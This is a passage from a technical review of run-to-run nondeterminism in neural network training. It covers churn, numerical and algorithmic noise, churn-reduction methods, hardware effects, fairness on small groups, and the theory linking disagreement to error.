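|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy regularization | 5.7% → 5.6% | 15.2% → 14.9% | 1× |
| Co-distillation | 5.7% → 4.3% | 15.2% → 11.5% | 2× |
| Co-distillation with entropy regularization | 5.7% → 4.2% | 15.2% → 11.1% | 2× |
| Ensemble of 2 models | 10.7% → 6.9% | – | 2× |
| Ensemble of 5 models | 10.7% → 4.1% | – | 5× |
| Snapshot ensemble | 10.7% → 6.1% | 20.7% → 14.4% | 1× |
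| Test-time augmentation (flips and crops) | 10.7% → 6.9% | 20.7% → 18.2% | 1× |
| Snapshot ensemble with test-time augmentation | 10.7% → 4.6% | 20.7% → 13.1% | 1× |

Entropy regularization follows from the part of the lemma about confidence. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, and training minimises

(1 − α) · loss + α · average entropy,

where α sets the strength of the push towards confident predictions. On its own this barely helps, and the change on CIFAR-10 is within the spread between runs. It also makes models overconfident. On ImageNet, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy (the expected calibration error) rose from 3.7 to 6.2 points.

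Co-distillation trains two models together and penalizes differences between their probabilities on the same examples. The penalty is the symmetric KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The researchers increase the penalty gradually because both models predict badly at the start. After training, they keep one of the two models.

The churn figures compare models from separate pairs, which had never trained together. It isn't obvious that training a model to agree with its partner would also make it agree more with models from other pairs. Training with a partner probably makes each model learn fewer of the peculiarities of its own run and more of what any run would learn.

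Co-distillation also raised accuracy, and a model with fewer errors has less room for churn, but this explains only a small part of the fall. With both methods combined, ImageNet errors fell by about 2% and churn by 27%. The paper reports the setting with the lowest churn for each method, which makes the results look slightly better.

Both methods act on outputs and neither rewards similar weights, so two co-distilled networks could agree on most inputs while their weights remain far apart.

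An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, and churn is then measured between two ensembles. With 20 models per ensemble, churn fell to 2.0%. Up to that size, it fell slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging brings the outputs closer together without changing how far apart the individual models' weights are.

A snapshot ensemble avoids the extra training by combining models saved during a single run. The learning rate falls to zero and jumps back up several times, and a model is saved at each low point. Summers and Dinneen used five snapshots on CIFAR-10, so every prediction required running five models. The method did not help on handwritten digits. On Penn Treebank, it reduced churn from 17.4% to 13.7% but made the language model slightly worse.

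Test-time augmentation runs a finished model on several altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or shifted versions, and averages the predictions. The CIFAR-10 figure in the table used 162 versions of each image. Churn fell by about a third without any change to either model's weights, so output agreement can change a lot even when the distance between the models' weights stays the same.

Averaging is the only method here that a verifier could apply to two ordinary models after training, because the others work only if the original trainer used them. It would lower the noise floor, but it might also reduce the effects of tampering, so the test would not necessarily become more sensitive.

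Methods that work on the weights have been less successful. Summers and Dinneen tried averaging the weights from different points in one training run, which Madhyastha and Jain (2019) had reported to help, but the outputs varied as much as before. They also tried averaging the gradient over small random shifts of the weights, to steer training away from sensitive regions, but this had no effect.

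Smooth activations are a more promising attempt to keep runs on similar paths. An activation is the function that a network applies to each unit's signal, and a common choice is ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. According to Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks*, such jumps can lock some units into a state early in training, and the other units then adjust around them. Small differences in the order of examples or updates decide which units lock, so runs end up in different solutions. Their alternative, SmeLU, replaces the corner with a curve of half-width β:

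- output 0 if x ≤ −β
- output (x + β)² / 4β if x is between −β and β
- output x if x ≥ β.

The slope now rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the curve. A wider curve usually makes predictions more reproducible but eventually reduces accuracy. Shamir and colleagues report that a well-chosen β can give both better reproducibility and better accuracy than ReLU, without an ensemble or a second model. They measure reproducibility mainly by how far each model's probabilities are from the average over several runs. This measures agreement between outputs, so it is only indirect evidence for their account of how the weights diverge.

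Simulations in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) fit this account. Networks with smooth activations differed less between runs than ReLU networks did, but more than linear networks. Rounding caused only negligible differences between convex models trained with the same initial weights and data order.

### When the training data differ as well

Some methods that reduce churn when only the seeds vary stop helping when the training data change. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks to classify molecules and materials in nine chemistry datasets. Each run used a different bootstrap, a random sample drawn with replacement from the same training set, so two runs shared about 40% of the examples. The accuracies of two runs differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, and churn was between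 8.0% and 21.8%.

Ensembles whose members all trained on one bootstrap sample did not reliably reduce this churn, and neither did averaging weights during training. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, because averaging over seeds removes variation caused by the seed but leaves the effects of the sample that every member shares. Bagging, which gives each member its own bootstrap sample, cut churn by 40% to 54%.

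Prastalo and Jablonka also propose twin-bootstrap, which resembles co-distillation except that the two partners train on different bootstrap samples and both make the final prediction. Its churn was typically 45% lower than that of bagging with two models, for the same training compute. On BACE, a dataset of drug-like molecules, churn fell from 16.1% for single models to 5.7%. The consistency penalty again compares only the partners' outputs. The training data differed in every comparison, so a verifier can't use these figures to estimate churn from numerical noise.

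## Different accelerators, and the classes and groups most affected

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, numerical noise alone caused about half the churn of fully independent runs for ResNet-32, and nearly all of it for ResNet-14. Zhuang and colleagues made the same comparison on several datasets and kinds of chip. Besides overall accuracy, they examined whether noise affects some classes of image or groups of people more than others.

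### Four conditions

The researchers trained their networks with both kinds of noise (as in ordinary training), with algorithmic noise only, with numerical noise only, and with neither, as a control in which every run should give the same model. They used three generations of NVIDIA GPU (the P100, V100 and RTX5000) and Google's TPU, a chip that runs its operations in a fixed order. They used a fourth GPU, the T4, only in the timing tests. They ran each setting ten times, or five times on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy on the V100 and its standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points.

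| Network and data | Both kinds of noise | Algorithmic only | Numerical only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 62.03 ± 0.91 | 62.35 ± 0.61 | 61.69 ± 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.32 ± 0.17 | 93.44 ± 0.05 | 93.41 ± 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.42 ± 0.25 | 73.35 ± 0.14 | 73.41 ± 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.58 ± 0.10 | 76.61 ± 0.10 | 76.60 ± 0.05 |

On ImageNet, the three averages are within 0.03 points of each other, but two models that differed only in numerical noise disagreed on 14.68% of the test images, or about 7,340 of 50,000. With algorithmic noise alone, the figure was 14.89%, about 100 images more.

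Zhuang and colleagues chose the ImageNet result as an example of a small gap between churn from algorithmic noise and churn from numerical noise, so it supports the one-bit study less strongly than it seems to. For most of their networks, algorithmic noise caused more churn. The share of the usual churn that rounding can produce therefore still seems to depend on the network and the training recipe.

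### Why the two kinds of noise do not add up

Zhuang and colleagues found that ImageNet churn with both kinds of noise was equal to the churn from one kind alone, or only slightly higher. It would have been close to 30% if the two kinds contributed separately. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the noise a system can show has an upper limit.

Saturation explains this limit better than the number of errors does, because two models with 76.6% accuracy could disagree on almost 47% of the images. It probably also explains the one-bit study's results. Suppose that 70% of all possible training runs would label a certain photograph "wolf" and 30% would label it "husky". Two unrelated runs then disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If numerical noise alone makes the runs unrelated, changing the seeds as well can't raise that probability.

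On ImageNet, fixing every seed would barely reduce churn unless the software were also deterministic. But fixing the seeds halved churn in the ResNet-32 experiment, so Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that developers should control all the sources of noise or none is too strong as a general rule.

### Differences between chips

Zhuang and colleagues compared chips by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Among the GPUs, the V100 showed the most churn and the largest weight distance from numerical noise. It also has the most cores for ordinary arithmetic (5,120, compared with 3,584 in the P100 and 3,072 in the RTX5000), and more parallel work allows more possible orders of addition. In a 2021 preprint, they attributed the difference to the number of cores, but in the published version they described this only as a possible reason. The comparison can't establish the cause because the three cards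 differ in many other ways.

Using the RTX5000's tensor cores did not remove the noise, although their design is similar to the TPU's. The noise probably remains because the GPU's ordinary cores still run the operations that the tensor cores don't support.

On the TPU, accuracy did not vary at all between noise-only runs. When the seeds varied, churn and weight distance were lower than on the GPUs, but the standard deviation of accuracy was not. A verifier who checked only the spread in accuracy would not notice that a source of noise was missing.

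Even a TPU rounds its sums, so the order of the data still matters. Zhuang and colleagues showed this by training small networks on CIFAR-10 and varying only the order of the images. In one setting, each batch contained all 50,000 training images, so the gradient at each step should have been mathematically the same in all ten runs. The trained models still disagreed on some test images, because changing the order of the images changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. (This reasoning assumes that each image kept the same random crop and flip in every run, which the paper does not discuss.) A verifier may therefore need to know the order of examples within each batch as well as which examples it contained.

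The network's design mattered more than the dataset. The small convolutional network was the only one without batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch. Adding it reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 points. The text doesn't give the noise condition for these two figures.

### Classes and groups

Accuracy on individual classes varied much more between runs than overall accuracy did. With a ResNet-18, the largest per-class standard deviation in accuracy was 4 times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100. Per-class accuracy varied widely in all three noise conditions.

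Zhuang and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA, about 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as hair colour. They compared results for men and women, and for young and old people. With both kinds of noise, the standard deviation of accuracy for old people was 3.3 times that for the whole test set. The standard deviation of the false negative rate (the share of true "yes" cases that the model misses) for men was 4.6 times the overall one.

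The groups with these large ratios had few "yes" training examples. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed men labeled "yes", and 4,037 showed old people labeled "yes". The paper concludes that noise disproportionately affects underrepresented groups.

### How much is due to small groups in the test set?

A score over few images varies more than a score over many, even if every image is equally unstable. If images change between right and wrong independently, the standard deviation of a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so a group with a quarter of the images should have twice the standard deviation of the overall score.

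We can use this rule to check the CelebA results. The last column of the table assumes that each group's share of the test set is the same as its share of the training set. The other columns give each group's standard deviation as a multiple of the overall standard deviation.

| Measure and group | Both kinds of noise | Algorithmic only | Numerical only | Expected from group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
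| Accuracy, old | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy, male | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy, female | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| False negatives, male | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| False negatives, old | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Group size explains almost all of the 4.6 and much of the 3.3, which is the highest of three estimates that average 2.5. A standard deviation from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so no single gap in the table is meaningful by itself. The results don't show that predictions for photographs of men with a "yes" label are less stable than those for photographs of women with the same label.

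The test set would contain about 170 such photographs of men. Numerical noise alone gave their false negative rate a standard deviation of 1.6 points, or fewer than three photographs. This variation still matters to the people whose results change. It also matters to a verifier, because two honest runs would differ by more than 4.5 points on this measure about one time in twenty. A verifier that applied a tolerance based on overall accuracy to a small group would reject many honest runs.

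The same rule predicts a ratio of 3.2 for an average CIFAR-10 class, which has a tenth of the test images, so a largest ratio of 4 among ten classes is unsurprising. For CIFAR-100 the rule predicts 10, and picking the largest of 100 imprecise estimates would raise this to about 16, but the reported ratio is 23. Some of the excess may come from classes that are harder than average, but predictions for images in the same class may also change together, for instance when one run learns a different boundary between two similar animals.

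### Larger gaps between identical runs

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) provide the clearest evidence that predictions for a whole class can change together, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. They trained six networks 16 times in each software set-up, with fixed seeds and on one type of GPU. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a large ResNet variant varied by 2.9 points, from 77.3% to 80.2%.

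Test-set size and the choice of statistic explain most of the difference between this result and the standard deviation of 0.28 points that Zhuang and colleagues measured on the same dataset. Pham and colleagues tested on 2,500 images instead of 10,000, which should double the standard deviation to about 0.56 points. The gap between the best and worst of 16 runs is usually about 3.5 standard deviations, or 2 points here. The average gap over the 11 software set-ups was slightly over 2 points, and the largest was 2.9.

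Sampling explains the results for individual classes less easily. In the same set of runs, accuracy on "camel" ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The test set had only 21 camels, so the worst run recognised 8 and the best 19. But the largest standard deviation for any class was 16.3 points, and it would be only 10.9 if a model's answer for each of 21 images were an independent coin toss, the most unstable case possible. The 16.3 figure is the most extreme result from many classes and set-ups, but it is still hard to explain unless several images tended to change together.

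Two features of the experiment may have increased the differences. The researchers kept the version of each model that did best on a separate validation set, so the models they compared could come from different points in training. Deep-learning libraries also prepare training data in parallel by default. Pham and colleagues warn that this can change the data order even with a fixed seed, so some of the runs may have differed in more than rounding.

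The results for small networks resemble the one-bit study's results on handwritten digits. LeNet-1, a network with about 7,000 weights, had a gap of 0.1 points with fixed seeds and 10.8 points with varying seeds. Fixing the seeds made no clear difference to the spread in accuracy for the three larger networks.

Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 people with deep-learning experience, and 84% did not know or were not sure that training runs with fixed seeds could differ.

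### Could training itself make small groups less stable?

Sampling in the test set is not the only reason a small group's results might vary. Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, give a reason that would apply even with an unlimited test set. They compare models trained with the same seeds on different GPUs and derive an upper limit on how much the loss for group *a* can change:

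change in loss ≤ ‖gₐ‖ · ρ + ½ · λₐ · ρ² + smaller terms.

Here ρ is the largest weight distance between the model trained on a reference GPU and the models trained on the other GPUs. The gradient gₐ describes how steeply the group's loss changes with the weights, and λₐ measures the curvature of that loss. The same weight distance can therefore affect one group more than another.

Group size affects the gradient. At a minimum of the overall loss, the groups' gradients cancel out when weighted by size, so if one group supplies 90% of the training examples and another supplies 10%, the smaller group's gradient has to be nine times as long. The second term is larger for groups whose examples lie close to the model's decision boundary.

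The argument gives only the maximum change, so the actual change can be much smaller. It is also weaker for a network that fits its training examples almost perfectly, because every group's gradient is then close to zero.

Nelaturu and colleagues ran their experiments on T4, V100, A100 and L4 GPUs. On a set of face photographs, the smallest racial group in the training data had the largest gradient, and its loss changed most from one GPU to another. Some classes were also more sensitive than others on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, so group size cannot fully explain the differences. They attribute these differences to the hardware, but a comparison between two GPUs also includes the variation between repeated runs on the same GPU.

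Such variation could have legal consequences. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes an earlier study that trained models repeatedly with the same seed and found that fairness measures varied by up to 12.6%. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the variation was sometimes large enough that one model met a US legal threshold on the test set and another failed it. These are the most extreme cases, and the sampling question applies to them too.

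### Finished models on newer chips

Rounding differences persist on newer hardware, but they have little effect once training is over. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and changed only the arithmetic used to run it. One of their models, a language model with 4 billion parameters, made yes-or-no decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. They ran it on NVIDIA's H100 and RTX 4090 and on AMD's MI350X.

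With standard 32-bit arithmetic, all 204,204 decisions matched those of a more precise 64-bit reference on all three GPUs. TF32, a faster format that rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA GPU and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both. A decision can change only if its score is closer to the threshold than the rounding error is large, which is rare.

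The arithmetic alone changed none of the fairness verdicts that Zhang and Chu had specified in advance. In a further analysis with survey weights, TF32 moved one gap between groups from 0.04999 to just over the limit of 0.05.

A change in 0.02% of decisions is far smaller than 14.68% churn, which suggests that most of the churn between noise-only runs comes from training, where small errors can grow over time. The comparison is indirect, because the 0.02% figure does not measure training noise and comes from different models and tasks than the ImageNet experiment.

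### A thousand models from one operation

How much the numerical differences grow depends on the training run. In 1,000 noise-only runs by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, all the models had different weights but nearly identical outputs. They trained a graph network to classify 2,708 scientific papers using the 5,429 citations between them. For each paper, the network added up information from the papers linked to it using index_add, the only operation whose results could vary between runs.

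The researchers switched determinism on and off separately for training and for running the finished model, and compared the outputs with those of a fully deterministic version.

| Training | Running the model | Average relative difference in outputs | Share of output values that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 0 | 0% |
| Deterministic | Not deterministic | 2.6 parts per million | 12% |
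| Not deterministic | Deterministic | 4.3 parts per million | 16% |
| Not deterministic | Not deterministic | 5.1 parts per million | 21% |

Differences of a few parts per million can change a label only if the top two classes are almost exactly tied. Churn was therefore probably close to zero, though the study does not report it. Training took less than a second, whereas the ImageNet runs had about 450,000 steps.

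### The cost of determinism

Deterministic software removes numerical noise between runs on a single type of device, but it can slow training. Zhuang and colleagues timed 100 training steps with and without it. In the table, 100% means that determinism adds no time.

| GPU time relative to ordinary training | P100 | V100 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten widely used networks | 101–211% | 101–185% | 101–196% |
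| Six-layer test network, filters from 1×1 to 7×7 | 284–746% | 129–241% | 117–196% |

GPU time was at most 7.46 times that of ordinary training, an overhead of 646%. The paper's abstract gives the overhead as 746%, but the chart shows GPU time relative to ordinary training, on a scale that starts at 100%. The worst case came from a test network with unusually large filters on the oldest GPU. On the V100, MobileNet took only 1% longer. The measurements cover only GPU computing time, so a full training run that also waits for data would slow down by less.

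Deterministic mode can be slower because it restricts the software to fewer kernels, which may not include the fastest one for a given operation. The slowdown therefore depends on which kernels are available. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that on an H100, the deterministic version of index_add took 161 microseconds and the ordinary version about 13. Training their graph network took 0.48 seconds with determinism and 0.18 without. For a plain sum of about four million numbers, however, their best deterministic method was only 0.2% slower than the fastest non-deterministic one on a V100 and 4.5% slower on the newer GH200. On an AMD GPU, a deterministic method was the fastest.

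## Why accuracy stays stable while individual predictions change

In the ImageNet experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, two models that differed only in numerical noise disagreed on about 7,340 of 50,000 images. Yet the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.05 points, or 25 images. The gains and losses must almost cancel out. Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, explains why, using about 350,000 trained networks. (He later revised the paper and renamed it *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*.)

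These runs used different seeds, so applying their results to numerical noise is an inference. The main support for it is that when Jordan trained for 128 epochs, changing a single weight caused almost as much churn as changing the seed.

### Lucky runs do not stay lucky

Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four durations: 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and some runs exceeded 95%.

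A run with 95% accuracy did not necessarily produce a better model than the other runs. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. After four epochs, they usually did. After 64 epochs, the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

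So the well-trained models differed in which images they got right, but hardly at all in how good they were.

### Independent errors

Jordan proposes that each image behaves like a separate biased coin. Some images come out right in every run, some in none, and the rest in a certain share of runs. Whether a run gets one image right is almost unrelated to whether it gets another right. The revised paper calls this hypothesis "independent errors".

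For example, after 64 epochs, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results are independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) should classify both correctly. The observed share was 21.84%, and the difference is well within the statistical error of 0.33 percentage points.

For each of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan then compared how often the networks classified both images correctly with how often they would if the two results were independent. The two rates differed by two percentage points or more for only five pairs. In the most extreme case, the expected rate was 46.76% and the actual rate was 59.78%.

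This comparison is a weak test. If every pair of images exceeded the prediction by just 0.01 points, no single pair would stand out, but the accuracy of whole runs would have a standard deviation of about one point. As a better test, Jordan checked whether independence predicts the spread in accuracy by simulating 10,000 coins with the measured probabilities. The simulation predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points for four-epoch training, but the actual value was 0.56. For 64-epoch training, it matched the actual distribution closely.

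### Why independent changes barely move the average

Let pᵢ be the share of runs that classify image i correctly. The probability that exactly one of two runs classifies it correctly is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Summing this over the test set gives m, the expected number of images that exactly one of the two runs gets right.

Each image that only one run classifies correctly moves the gap between the two scores by one in that run's favour. If there are m such images and the errors are independent, the gap behaves like the position of someone who takes m steps, each forwards or backwards at random. Most of the steps cancel out, so the gap is typically about √m images.

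Suppose a test set has 10,000 images. On 1,000 of them, each run chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer as if by a fair coin toss, and on the rest every run gives the same answer. Two runs will differ on about 500 images, or 5% of the test set, but the number they get right will typically differ by only about √500, or 22 images, which is 0.22 percentage points of accuracy. With a test set 100 times as large and the same proportion of random answers, the runs would still differ on about 5% of the images, but the typical gap in accuracy would shrink to 0.022 points.

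We can check this against the earlier noise-only runs. The standard deviation of a single run's score should be √(m/2) images, and m is at most the number of images on which two runs disagree.

- The noise-only ResNet-14 runs disagreed on about 1,050 images, so independent errors would allow a standard deviation of at most 0.23 points. The measured value was 0.22.
- The noise-only ResNet-32 runs disagreed on about 370 images, which gives at most 0.14 points. Their accuracy varied by about 0.1.

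The check is rough, and the second case has only five runs. But those runs all use the same seed, and they suggest that errors are also close to independent when only rounding varies.

### Test-set variance and distribution-wise variance

A test set is a sample from a much larger population of possible inputs. Distribution-wise variance is how much a model's true accuracy on that population varies between runs. Jordan proves that the variance measured on a test set overestimates distribution-wise variance on average, because it also includes sampling noise from the finite test set.

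To remove the luck, he subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce by themselves. If V is the variance of test-set accuracy between runs and n is the number of test images, the estimate is

distribution-wise variance = n/(n − 1) · [ V − (1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ].

The formula follows from the standard result that the variance of an average of n quantities is the average covariance over all n² ordered pairs. (Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.) In n of those pairs, an image is paired with itself and contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so subtracting these terms leaves only pairs of different images. We want the average covariance of the remaining pairs because true accuracy can vary between runs only if different images tend to become right or wrong together. The factor n/(n − 1) adjusts for the subtracted pairs.

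After 64 epochs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.033 points, compared with about 0.15 on the test set. The table lists this result and several others, all from runs with different seeds. The row for fast training comes from *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024), which repeated the analysis with a different network and 10,000 runs in each of six settings.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
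|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.148 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs, learning rate doubled | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10, fast training, six settings | 0.116–0.157 | 0.018–0.037 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base, adapted to detect paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, adapted to detect paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The 2024 result isn't fully independent, because it is a replication by the same author on the same images. It does correct the impression from the first paper that long training makes true accuracy stable. The fast runs lasted at most 20 epochs, but their distribution-wise standard deviation was still four to seven times smaller than their test-set standard deviation. Jordan concludes that stability depends on how far training has converged, not how long it lasts.

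The last two rows show why the estimator is useful. Jordan fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) two language models, BERT-Base and BERT-Large, 1,000 times each. Both looked unstable, and BERT-Large's scores varied only about three times as much as BERT-Base's. But almost all of the variation in BERT-Base was luck on a validation set of 408 examples, while BERT-Large's came almost entirely from real differences in model quality between runs. Distribution-wise variance is therefore not always small.

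The estimates of variance in true accuracy for seed-varied runs can serve as an upper limit for numerical noise, assuming those runs also contained ordinary numerical noise. When seeds and rounding both vary, the variance in true accuracy is the average variance between reruns of the same seed plus the variance between the averages of different seeds. The second part can't be negative, so with the same training recipe, and averaged over seeds, rounding alone cannot cause more variance than rounding and seeds together.

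Overall accuracy can stay stable even when accuracy on individual classes changes between runs. If one run gets more cats right and fewer dogs, and another does the reverse, the positive covariances within each class and the negative covariances between classes cancel in the average. The camel results of Pham and colleagues suggest that images in one class sometimes change together. Applying the estimator to each class separately would show how much they do, but it requires enough runs to measure pᵢ for every image.

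The results also affect how much a verifier can learn from a published score. If the standard deviation is 0.15 points, a developer who trains 20 times with different seeds and publishes the best result would typically report a score about 0.28 points above average. With a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.033 points, that model's expected advantage on new data is only about 0.01 points. A verifier who reran the training honestly would probably get a lower score, even though nobody had altered the model.

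### When churn equals the error rate

Independent errors explain why accuracy is stable, but not why there is so much churn. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagree with each other about as often as each is wrong. In principle, their churn could be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate.

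Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues expected networks that shared their training data to agree much more, but the networks agreed only slightly more. The results below are from one experiment with 100 ResNet-18 models per setting, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between runs | Error rate | Churn |
|---|---|---|
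| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

One explanation is that the runs, taken together as an ensemble, are class-wise calibrated. This means that of all the images that 70% of runs label "cat", 70% really are cats, and that the same holds for every other class and percentage.

With two classes, the theorem has a short derivation, which starts with the images that a fraction q of runs label "cat" and a fraction 1 − q label "dog".

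- Two independent runs disagree if the first predicts "cat" and the second "dog", or the reverse. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, a share q of these images are cats, and a run gets a cat wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are dogs, and a run gets a dog wrong with probability q. The expected error is again 2q(1 − q).

Churn and error are equal for every value of q, so they are equal overall. The same holds with more than two classes. Let hₖ be the share of runs that predict class k for an input. Expected agreement between two runs is the average of Σ hₖ² over inputs. Expected accuracy is the average of hₖ for the true class, and calibration makes this equal to the average of Σ hₖ².

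In a calibrated group of images, the correct label is distributed like the prediction of another run. Averaged over many images, a run therefore disagrees with the correct label as often as it disagrees with another run. On a single image, however, churn can be much higher or lower than the error.

If calibration is imperfect, churn and error differ by at most the class-aggregated calibration error. This is the gap between the share of runs that predict a class and how often that class is correct, pooled across classes and averaged over all the shares that occur.

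### Predicting the spread in accuracy

Jordan combines calibration with independent errors to predict the variance in test-set accuracy. With two classes, two runs disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so churn is the average of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Calibration makes that equal to the error rate, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is therefore half the error rate. Independent errors make the variance of accuracy equal to that average divided by n, which gives

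variance of test-set accuracy = error / (2n).

For a classifier with 10% error and 10,000 test examples, the variance in test accuracy between runs is 0.1 / 20,000, or 0.000005, so the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. The textbook formula for the variance, error × (1 − error) / n, assumes that all examples are equally difficult and would give a standard deviation of 0.30 points. This is too high because most real examples are easy enough that nearly every run gets them right.

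Jordan tested the formula on the 126 ways of splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Its predictions matched the measured values with an R² of 0.996. For more than two classes, he proved only a lower bound, error / (nk²) for k classes, which is far below the real values.

Jordan called the variance "inevitable" in his original title because a calibrated ensemble must have it. If every run made the same predictions, the ensemble would be 100% confident in all of them, including the wrong ones, so it couldn't be calibrated. But a developer can still reduce churn by giving up some calibration. In Jordan's 2024 replication, test-time augmentation lowered the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.142–0.157 points to 0.116–0.128, but raised the class-aggregated calibration error from 0.023–0.031 to 0.043–0.053.

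### Kirsch and Gal's objection

In principle, the theorem makes it possible to estimate a model's error without labelled data, by training the model twice and counting how often the two runs disagree. Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this is circular. The estimate is reliable only if the ensemble is calibrated on the data in question, and checking that requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

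Calibration on one set of inputs also may not carry over to another. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and sorted the test images by how much the networks disagreed. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, even though the test and training images came from the same distribution. It was worse still on a dataset that mixed in images from another source. So the guarantee is weakest where disagreement is high, which is where an estimate of the error would be most useful. Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration, so it explains less than it appears to.

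Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about circularity. After seeing a draft of the note, they added a caveat to their final version that needing labels would defeat the method's purpose. They maintain that calibration can apparently be assumed when the test data resemble the training data.

In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off even while calibration kept getting worse. They conclude that this relationship is real but that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it.

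### Testing the theorem on the earlier experiments

The churn figures from the previous sections allow a further test. The ResNet-14 and ResNet-18 figures are from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, the ResNet-50 figures are from Zhuang and colleagues, and the others are from Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

| Network and data | What varied | Churn | Error | Churn ÷ error |
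|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | Seeds and numerical noise | 10.7% | 10.0% | 1.07 |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | Numerical noise only | 10.5% | 10.0% | 1.05 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Seeds and numerical noise | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 classifier | Seeds and numerical noise | 26.8% | 26.7% | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Seeds and numerical noise | 20.7% | 28.1% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Numerical noise only | 14.7% | 23.4% | 0.63 |
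| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Numerical noise only | 3.7% | 8.25% | 0.45 |

The equality holds well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the seeds vary, but it fails on ImageNet because the theorem's assumption of calibration does not hold there. With churn of 20.7% and an error rate of 28.1%, the calibration error must be at least 0.074. The ImageNet runs share more of their mistakes than a calibrated ensemble would. One possible reason, which none of these experiments tests, is that many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so every run may confidently predict an object other than the one in the official label.

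The ImageNet gap is not specific to rounding. ResNet-50 runs that differed only in algorithmic noise had 14.9% churn, almost the same as runs that differed only in numerical noise.

The ResNet-32 gap is different, because fully independent runs of the same network had about 8% churn, close to the error rate. Fixing the seeds removed more than half of the churn without changing the error rate. The noise-only reruns therefore repeat many of each other's mistakes, which a run with a different seed might not make. This makes the reruns overconfident as an ensemble. Images that 95% of them label "cat" are cats less than 95% of the time, at least on average over cases with such high agreement.

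Churn measures only the uncertainty that comes from whatever varied between the runs, so it can be lower than the error rate. Deterministic reruns of ResNet-32 on a CPU had zero churn but still misclassified about 8% of the images. When only numerical noise varied, using churn to estimate this network's error would give 3.7% instead of 8.25%. Likewise, a verifier can learn something about how a model was trained from a rerun that closely matches it, but not whether the model's predictions are right.

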